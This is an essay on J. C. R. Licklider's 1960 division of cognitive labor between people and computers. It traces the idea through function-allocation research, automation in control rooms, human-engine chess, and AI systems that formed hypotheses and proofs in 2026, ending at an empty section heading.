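# Licklider's division of cognitive labor between humans and computers

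## What Licklider proposed in 1960, and why

In March 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis", a close, interactive partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together. His paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), divided the work of thinking between them. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria for judging whether a result is good, correct or finished, and evaluate the results. Computers would do the "routinizable" work (work that can be reduced to a procedure), such as searching, calculating, plotting and testing a stated model. The division also bears on who ought to have control over a task, but Licklider wrote almost entirely about who does it better.

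Licklider had become known for his research on hearing and on the intelligibility of distorted speech. By 1960 he headed the psychology and information-systems departments at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In October 1962 he became the first director of the Pentagon's Information Processing Techniques Office, where he launched the research program his paper had outlined, as Fano recounts in *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (1998), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences.

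### Computing in the late 1950s

A scientist who wanted a calculation in those years usually worked out the problem in full, took it to a programmer and waited for the computer to run it in a queue of other jobs, an arrangement called batch processing. Licklider asked his readers to imagine directing a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The battle is over by the time it produces a 20-foot sheet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

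Besides causing delays, batch processing required programmers to foresee every alternative. When an unforeseen one came up, the whole process stopped until somebody extended the program. This worked for people who already knew exactly what to ask, but it did not help with what Licklider called formulative thinking, which is working out what the problem is. He wanted people to use computers at that earlier stage, proceeding by guided trial and error while the computer revealed flaws in their reasoning.

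He had seen something closer to this in air defense. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a military network in which computers combined reports from many radars and helped officers direct fighters against bombers. In the experimental version, operators watched processed radar tracks on large screens and pointed at positions with a light gun. Licklider had worked with the psychologists at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the system. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, traces his later ideas to his 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking".

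SAGE was an example of what to avoid as well as a model. Licklider wrote that in some large control systems, the remaining operators mostly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, so the people were there more to help than to be helped. He called such systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiotic. He also excluded ordinary tools, which extend a person's arm or eye while the person supplies all the initiative and direction. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds in the tree.

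### The 1957 record of his own working hours

Licklider looked to his own working day for a reason to think that the partnership would be worth building. He could find no study of scientific thinking comparable to the time-and-motion studies of factory labor. So in the spring and summer of 1957, with himself as the only subject, he tried to track what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mainly keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned.

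Licklider reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into "getting into a position to think", to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, but once the graphs were finished, the relations were obvious. He once had to compare six experiments on how speech intelligibility depends on the speech-to-noise ratio. Each experimenter had defined or measured that ratio differently. He spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he needed to know.

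He told a similar story decades later, in an interview with Aspray and Norberg (*J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, 1988). One of his engineering students, Jerry Elkind, had plotted experimental results on a stack of graph paper too large for anyone to see all at once. The two men marked each data point with a heavy blob and laid a hundred or so sheets on the floor of an MIT building. When they looked down from a mezzanine, the pattern was obvious.

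Licklider's analysis of his own working time is thin evidence. He called it preliminary and informal, admitted that the sampling was inadequate and hoped that his own pattern was not typical. He printed no log and no breakdown of the 85 percent. Fano later described a "detailed and lengthy" analysis in which some 85 percent of research time went to routine clerical or mechanical operations. Both claims are stronger than Licklider's own. Licklider gave 85 percent as the share of time he spent preparing to think, and said only that his activities had been *mainly* clerical. Preparation can also take judgment. For example, someone had to decide which common measure was suitable before the six speech experiments could be converted to it.

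I would put more weight on a remark that has no number attached. -->

Licklider found that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, had determined "to an embarrassingly great extent" which problems he took on. If that was common, drudgery kept scientists from pursuing some questions as well as taking up their time. His record of how one man spent his time supports giving the plotting and calculating to a machine, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine could also do the work that filled the other 15 percent of his time.

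### Who was to do what

Licklider set out the functions of each partner in running prose. The table pairs them where they correspond.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and supply the motivation | Carry out the routine operations that fill the intervals between decisions |
| Form hypotheses | Turn hypotheses into testable models and test them against data |
| Ask questions | Answer questions |
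| Think of mechanisms, procedures and models | Simulate the mechanisms and models, carry out the procedures, display the results |
| Remember roughly that somebody once did relevant work, and where it may have appeared | Retrieve data that the person has roughly designated, and present them for approval |
| Define criteria, judge the machine's contributions and guide the line of thought | Make elementary evaluations of proposed actions where a formal statistical analysis is possible |
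| Handle very improbable situations when they arise | Diagnose, match patterns and recognize relevance, with a "clearly secondary status" |
| Fill gaps where the program has no applicable routine | Transform data, plot graphs, interpolate and extrapolate |

The roles overlap more than the one-line version suggests. Both people and machines would evaluate: the machine could weigh courses of action by statistics, decision theory or game theory when there was enough basis for a formal analysis. The machine would also match patterns, though Licklider expected people to be better at it. He noted that the improbable situations left to people might each be very unlikely, but that their combined probability is often far too large to neglect.

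### His reasons

Licklider based the division on the different capacities of people and computers. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with a great many nervous channels active in parallel, able to reprogram themselves as new information arrives. Computers are fast and accurate but perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time, within the limits of their programs. People use redundant languages built around whole objects and actions, while computers use sparse codes, usually with two symbols. Each could therefore readily do what was difficult or impossible for the other. Licklider thought this contrast was essentially valid, but he warned that general statements about computers were hazardous because their capabilities were growing almost daily.

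Psychologists had drawn up such contrasts before. Deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines is known as function allocation, and its classic text is the Fitts list, which a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts produced in 1951 for planners of American air-traffic control. The group credited people with six advantages over the machines of the day:

- detecting faint light and sound
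- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at working fast, applying force smoothly, repeating tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. The group said that nobody had succeeded in building a machine capable of induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general principle, but cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

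Licklider's division is much like that of Fitts's group, since forming a hypothesis is largely inductive work and tracing its consequences is largely deductive. But Fitts's group held that a person can attend to only one problem at a time while a machine can handle several, whereas Licklider held that people have many parallel channels and computers do one thing at a time. Both views were defensible, since the group meant conscious attention and Licklider meant the nervous system. The disagreement suggests that this kind of ranking depends heavily on the level of description. Later researchers objected to allocating work by such lists at all.

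Fitts's group also thought people were poor at monitoring automatic machinery and doubted that they could reliably take over when it failed. Licklider left rare events to people, which looks vulnerable to that objection. But the person in his proposal works with the machine throughout instead of watching it run, and Fitts's group had recommended giving people active roles.

Another reason was language, which he thought might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Instructions to a computer specify a course, meaning each step and the order of the steps, while instructions to a person specify a goal and a criterion for knowing when the task is done. Someone traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, knows the destination and keeps reducing the remaining distance, without starting from a detailed route.

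This described programming in 1960, which Licklider hoped to change. He saw two ways to do so. Programs could search for their own solutions, though this had so far been demonstrated only in principle, and users could call up ready-made pieces of program by name. He expected that computers would eventually devise their own procedures for achieving stated goals. Such a machine would choose the course, but someone would still have to state the goal and the criterion. The contrast between goals and courses therefore explains why people had to spell out every step in 1960, but it isn't a reason for them to keep doing so.

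In 1988 Licklider summed up the division for Aspray and Norberg as "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic", that is, between rules of thumb that often help without guaranteeing an answer and procedures that specify every step. The creative part of work seemed to him to depend heavily on heuristics, while in the routine parts "you could see exactly how to get a computer to do" the work. By that test, the boundary depends on what programmers know how to automate, and it moves as they learn more. Licklider was looking back after 28 years, but his account fits the paper, in which he never claimed that hypotheses or judgments were beyond machines in principle.

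### The qualifications

The paper's opening summary assigns goals, hypotheses, criteria and evaluations to people without any time limit, but Licklider qualified this in the body. People would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years", and in many operations the two partners' contributions would blend too completely to separate neatly. If a person and a computer both came up with relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer then suggested a course of action that agreed with the person's intuition, it would be hard to say which of them had made the decision. Licklider did not think this case far-fetched, because SAGE already suggested courses of action.

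He also doubted that the symbiosis would last, writing that it seemed "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought exclusively human. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors. Licklider preferred to concede the distant future to machines rather than argue with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

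Licklider claimed only the interim before machines could think alone as the period for human-computer symbiosis. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that this is hardly a dated prediction. He was firmer about the order of events, with a partnership coming first and then, quite possibly, machines that do most of the thinking without people.

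### A forecast, and a norm left unstated

Nearly everything in this argument is a forecast about whether people or computers will be better at each task. Whether people *should* set the goals and judge the results is a question of norms, which calls for a different kind of reason. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation that the surgeon understands far better, because it is the patient's body. Licklider offered no reason of that kind. He wrote that people would set the goals "of course", and he took existing authority for granted. When he discussed speech recognition, for instance, he worried that one can hardly take a military commander away from his work to teach him to type, but he assumed that the commander would make the decision.

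By Licklider's own reasoning, his case for having people form hypotheses would no longer hold if machines became better at it. An argument for leaving people the final say, such as the one behind rules that keep a human in the loop to approve, correct or stop an automated system, needs reasons that he did not give.

Licklider also promised less than he may seem to have. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, in which a person with a machine does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone. Licklider claimed that the partnership would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone", which is augmentation. He came nearest to synergy when he hoped that the pair would think as no human brain had thought and process data in a way that no machine of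 1960 approached, but he did not promise that it would outperform later machines.

In 1960 it hardly mattered whether a person working with a computer was compared with a person alone or with the better of the two alone, because no machine could do the whole job by itself. Once a machine can, the two comparisons may give opposite results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. That second figure is based on only 171 of the effects, and results varied widely between experiments.

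## How the division fared from 1960 to 2025 in computing, control rooms and chess

### What Licklider paid to have built

From 1962 to 1964 Licklider could fund the kind of machine he had described. His Pentagon office, part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), had a larger budget for computer research than any other federal agency. He gave priority to time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among users so quickly that each can work as if alone on the machine. Eight of the first nine organizations he funded in 1963 had some connection with time-sharing.

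Licklider favored time-sharing partly because of cost. He had written in 1960 that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to think alongside one person. But early time-sharing systems couldn't support the heavy use of graphics that a close partnership seemed to need, and Wesley Clark, who designed the interactive TX-2 computer, opposed time-sharing at MIT for that reason. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, asked Licklider for money to build a workstation around a local computer. Licklider had him connect a display to a shared computer in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive. Licklider did admire Sketchpad, a 1963 program that let a person draw on the TX-2's screen with a light pen, and he chose its creator, Ivan Sutherland, to succeed him at ARPA.

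Over the following decades, interactive computers came to do most of the tasks that Licklider had assigned to machines. Statistical programs plotted and transformed data, simulations ran people's models, and search engines found half-remembered papers. Spreadsheets, available for personal computers from 1979, let people change one assumption and see the consequences at once. This was close to the guided trial and error that Licklider wanted for formulative thinking.

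The division became so common that Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson called it the "standard partnership" in their book *Machine, Platform, Crowd*. In this partnership, people use intuition and judgment, and computers do the math and record keeping. Collins quotes their description in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, along with their warning that the arrangement sometimes works badly.

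In 1965 Sutherland, who was then running Licklider's old office, pointed out that good tools for routine work don't show that the rest of the work needs a person. People were discussing a laboratory in which mathematicians would prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland said the laboratory would be "useless" if a machine could prove new theorems by itself. Licklider had already helped fund research in that direction, since four of the first nine organizations he supported received money for artificial intelligence.

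### Jordan's paradox

Researchers who studied automation in cockpits and factories doubted that anyone could divide work sensibly by asking whether people or machines do each task better, which was the method behind both Licklider's division and the Fitts list.

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan described a paradox in comparing people with machines. The designer has to describe what a person does in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, force or rate of error. But once engineers have that description, they can build a machine that meets it and usually exceeds it, so the comparison always tends toward removing the person. Jordan's conclusion about anyone who can be measured on a machine's scale was that "we do not really need him any more". He accepted the facts in the lists but objected to their use. He argued that designers should treat people and machines as complements,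 because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that the comparison changed how engineers treated the people who remained. According to the paper, human engineering tried from the beginning to use training, design and automation to make people as reliable as the machines beside them.

Paul Fitts had seen the paradox before Jordan published it. In 1962 he wrote that a full understanding of how a person performs a function should allow engineers to build a device that performs it as well or better, and that failure to build one showed only how little psychologists understood. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". His group's list can be partly defended, though, because it didn't reduce people to poor machines. It credited them with abilities such as inductive reasoning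 and judgment, which nobody in 1951 could describe in a machine's terms.

That defense holds only while nobody can automate those abilities, and automation turned out not to require the description Jordan had in mind. Some chess programs now learn to judge positions by playing against themselves, without anyone writing down how a grandmaster does it. Licklider's 1988 test for routine work also fails, because a programmer can produce a machine that does a task without being able to say how the task is done.

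### What happens to the person who handles the exceptions

Licklider assigned very improbable situations to people. Many designers of automated plants did the same, but because they couldn't work out how to automate them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined how this affects the people who must handle those situations, mainly in process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from aircraft.

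The operator of an automated process has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

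Operators' knowledge also fades, as does their sense of what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Bainbridge also suspected that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

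Watching is no easier, since psychologists' studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more accurately, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. When the operator and the computer disagree, it isn't clear whose answer should stand, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

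Working with the computer throughout would keep the human partner in Licklider's scheme in practice, but less so as the computer takes over more of the preparation. Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn less about a process from displays so good that they never had to think about the information. If she was right, some of the hours Licklider spent plotting graphs may also have taught him what to look for in them.

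She suggested remedies as well:

- operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator
- plants that can shut down cheaply could do so automatically
- automatic systems could fail obviously, instead of hiding a growing fault by correcting for it
- where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer could use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even at some cost in efficiency

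Each remedy has limits. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies. The most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training. The paper argues from other people's experiments and doesn't measure how often operators fail in practice. The results of those experiments are also mixed. In one, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer too. In another, an autopilot hurt performance on a single simple control task but improved it in a complex cockpit simulator.

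### Whether anyone can allocate tasks by strengths

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the whole method of allocating tasks from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (the "MABA-MABA" of the title). They argued that automation transforms the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot move one task from a person to a machine and leave everything else as it was. A list drawn up beforehand therefore describes people doing work that the automation will change.

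An experiment with pilots that Bainbridge had reported shows the kind of effect they meant, because handing the flying to an autopilot also changed how the pilots planned. Under autopilot, the pilots said they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was coping. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

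Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?" But an engineer still has to decide whether a particular valve will close by itself or wait for an operator, and good teamwork doesn't settle that. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who spent much of his career on the subject, observed in 2004 that nobody had yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, granted that the critics had raised real problems but thought their remedies could cripple the discipline if widely adopted.

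A list of strengths is a reasonable first guess about which tasks to give people and which to give computers, but a poor prediction of how the work will go once the tasks are divided. Designers could start with that guess, see how it affects the work and then revise it. They seem to have found this hard. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) saw little progress in balancing the roles of people and computers after more than 60 years.

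Most of this dispute concerns performance. *Function allocation in complex systems* also raises the question of who should make the allocation, and includes the people who commission, sponsor and use a system as well as its designers. Bainbridge had noted a related reason for keeping people involved, that the public may refuse to accept a high-risk system without them. This reason applies even if the operator does the job badly.

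### Chess with a partner

Control rooms differ so much that it's hard to say whether a partnership did better than a person or a machine would have done alone. Chess is easier to judge because the rules set the goal and the criterion for success, and tournament results can be counted. But since people don't have to set the goal or the criterion, chess tests only the part of Licklider's division in which a person suggests ideas and evaluates what the machine returns.

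Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, at Advanced Chess, a form of the game in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine, during play. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers, but this match ended 3–3. The engines seem to have removed his advantage in calculation, though six games are too few to show much.

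Freestyle chess let teams use any people and computers they liked. In 2005 Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs running several engines on three computers, won a freestyle tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The story became a favorite illustration of people and machines working together, though Collins found one telling of it somewhat optimistic.

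One tournament can't establish a rule that general. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used far more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He took 850 performances from the eight freestyle events that one sponsor held between 2005 and 2008, and compared them with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. Regan then had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyze the positions and scored the play in three ways:

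- how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move
- how much worse the chosen moves were, on average, by Stockfish's evaluation
- the same average error, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was

Freestyle teams produced 85 of the top 100 performances measured by agreement with Stockfish, when an even split would have given them about 50. On both measures of error, they fell slightly short of an even share. Regan traced this shortfall to one series of engine matches, CEGT, in which the engines made smaller errors than in other computer events. Those engines also had more time for their moves than the freestyle teams did, which may explain part of the difference.

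This is decent evidence that the teams of 2005 to 2008 at least kept up with engines alone, but weaker evidence of synergy. Regan compared the quality of moves instead of counting wins between teams and engines, and choosing the same moves as a later engine is only an indirect sign of strength. He had chosen Stockfish 4 to correct a possible bias in his earlier study, which used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many of the freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka.

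The human partner's contribution apparently had little in common with ordinary chess skill. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. The players competed alone in ordinary chess and consulted engines in "centaur" chess. In engine chess, they chose and tuned an engine that then played by itself. In ordinary games, a rating advantage of 183 points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur and engine games, this effect almost disappeared.

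The strength of the engine didn't explain the results either, probably because everyone could get a good one. Players did differ in their skill at working with engines, which Krakowski and colleagues estimated from earlier results in those formats. That skill had no relation to ordinary chess ability, or even a negative one. So people could still add something, but stronger chess players weren't better at it. They also had less room to add anything as they gave more of the play to engines, since draws rose from 39 percent of ordinary games to 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine games. The last figure comes from a small sample of 122 engine games in the main analysis.

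### Correspondence chess and the 33rd final

Correspondence chess should give a human partner the best chance to contribute, because players have days to consider each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), described how that chance had narrowed by the time he won the 32nd world championship. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a score of plus 12, meaning 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won with plus 2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

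Edwards could still point to games from a few years earlier in which he had found something the engines missed. In one, he played a rook move that a leading book on the opening didn't mention and whose value engines of the time couldn't detect. By the championship final, he thought slow maneuvering in positions with locked pawns might be the main hope left for people. He tried it against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board. Edwards spent 37 moves getting the pawn as far as b5. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game was a draw.

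The trend went further in the next final, which 17 players began in November 2022 and finished on August 11, 2025, after 136 games. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) recorded 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 of them because A. S. Dronov, a former world champion, died suddenly. The ten players credited with those wins drew all their other games and now share the title, although their play did not separate them from the remaining finalists.

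This is strong evidence that human input no longer decides who wins among the best correspondence players. It doesn't prove that human input had become worthless, because no engine entered the final without a human partner, and so we can't tell whether these players did better than their engines would have done alone. Draws can also hide what either partner adds, since a better idea from a person or a machine may not change the score if both sides defend well enough.

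The final also doesn't challenge Licklider's assignment of goals and criteria to people, because people had fixed both before the first move. Now they are reconsidering those choices. In 2023 the federation's congress considered a proposal for a new tiebreaker that might encourage more competitive play. The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the organizers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to take part. Tani proposed postponing the 35th to 2027. Yet entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players work toward titles such as grandmaster, rose from 1,023 in 2023 to 1,086 in 2024. Engines can find the best move under any rules the federation adopts, but whether a game that nearly always ends in a draw is still worth playing depends on what the players want from it.

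## AI systems that form hypotheses and judge results, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, people could give an AI system a goal in ordinary English and let it work out the steps. This removed Licklider's contrast between the instructions computers need and those people need. It also let AI systems work for much longer stretches and take on parts of the four roles he had given to people: setting goals, forming hypotheses, choosing criteria and evaluating results.

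Research tests these roles better than chess does, since somebody has to decide what to look for and what would count as finding it.

### Three discoveries from the fall of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

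Three days later, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem about networks that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The fastest earlier algorithms either relied on random choices or were very slightly slower.

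The third discovery concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination can take 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same day.

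The table shows who filled each role. It splits goals into final aims (what the work is for) and intermediate aims (what to try along the way).

| Role | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning tree | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final aim | Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on it | An old open problem; who gave it to the model: not reported | A hypothesis from 1999; who gave it to the model: not reported |
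| Intermediate aims | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Not reported | The model, for the core algorithm |
| Hypotheses and main ideas | Alpöge and Claude | GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model | An internal Claude model |
| Criterion | A formal statement that people had written before the proof | Correct, linear-time and free of random choices, a target people had set | Faster than exponential time, a target people had set |
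| Checking | Proof-checking programs, mostly run by outside mathematicians | The three authors | Proof-checking software and AI models |
| Explaining | Unfinished | The three authors | Mostly AI-written text; people understand "some parts" |

### Who had the ideas

People contributed least to the 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic reported that its model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. People contributed nearly as little to the spanning-tree algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes Khanna and his two coauthors, who described their main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified, simplified and clarified the result. This nearly reverses Licklider's 1960 arrangement, in which a person had the idea and a machine tested it.

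The Riemann proof was more of a partnership. By Alpöge's account, he wanted to combine two ideas he had seen in a much simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right place to try them on the full problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. For example, the argument applies a construction called a theta lift many times in a chain, and Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of the length of the sum they were studying. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

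It is hard to know whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier request about the hypothesis, which Claude had been unable to resolve. That suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, but he may also have had a stronger model by the fall.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, ran a small experiment that bears more directly on what a human idea can add. She had long been convinced that a group of conjectures from 2019 were false and had an approach for refuting them. The approach failed on the mathematical objects that she and her student Shyan Akmal tried, and Akmal's notes lay untouched from March 2023. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model used the same approach to refute two well-known hypotheses about how quickly computers can solve certain problems.

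Vassilevska Williams then gave two less powerful Claude models Akmal's notes, the conjectures and a 1982 paper that contained the missing object. Both models refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts. She ran each model only once with the notes, and she already knew which old paper to attach, so the test doesn't reliably measure how much the notes helped. But it suggests that a weaker model can depend on a human for an idea that a stronger model finds itself. Vassilevska Williams doubted that even the stronger model had found the idea unaided, because it drew on years of work and intuitions from her field.

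By the fall of 2026, then, AI was forming hypotheses at the highest level of mathematics, sometimes with a person and sometimes without one.

### What Lean checks

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a correct result and check whether a given result qualifies. In mathematics, Lean now does much of the checking. It is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, its large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

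A theorem in Lean has a statement, which defines the claim to be proved, and a proof, which supplies the steps. A core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It can check proofs too long for anyone to read, such as Alpöge's, which runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that every file passed, and that a second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted the nearly 1.5 million items on which the theorems depend.

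The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one the author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An author might write this in Lean using the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

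A statement can also be true but weaker than the author's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard noted that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did. One of the papers settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

People wrote the criterion for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, and the model had no part in choosing it. Loeffler and Stoll, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), described a project that put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement. When Alpöge released his proof, volunteers used two separate programs to confirm that it proved exactly that statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities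 certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI now does some of this work. The company Axiom used its AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was the system's proof of it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes like the one with zero, because a false statement has no proof. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the statement is true but less general than the intended theorem.

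With 3-SAT, AI models also took over the comparison that people had organized for the Riemann proof. AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version, according to Anthropic's paper, which McCallef quotes in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Within days, some human researchers had posted simpler proofs, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

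None of this helps anyone decide what is worth proving. Lean checks a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Long before Lean existed, mathematicians cared about the hypothesis because of what it implies about primes and how much other mathematics connects to it.

### Evaluation beyond correctness

Mathematicians usually want to understand why a theorem is true as well as know that it is, and human understanding still lags behind machine verification. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, wrote that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knew a result was true until he had studied it and convinced himself.

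That could take a while for the longest proofs. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. His draft of November 22 ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 claims that it did not prove outright. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found OpenAI's proof of it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. People are therefore using AI to understand AI's proofs, and a reader who needs that help isn't evaluating the work independently.

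Outside mathematics, researchers often have no tool like Lean to settle whether a result is correct. In November 2026 a Stanford physicist posted a paper that claimed to present a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgments. The heads of OpenAI shared it widely. Oppenheim judged in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper did not come close to such a theory. He wrote that the approach had stalled in the 1980s, and that the paper sidestepped a few of the problems from that time and assumed away or ignored the rest. He had to know what a theory of quantum gravity needs to explain to reach that verdict, and no program could check that for him line by line.

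### Tests of research judgment

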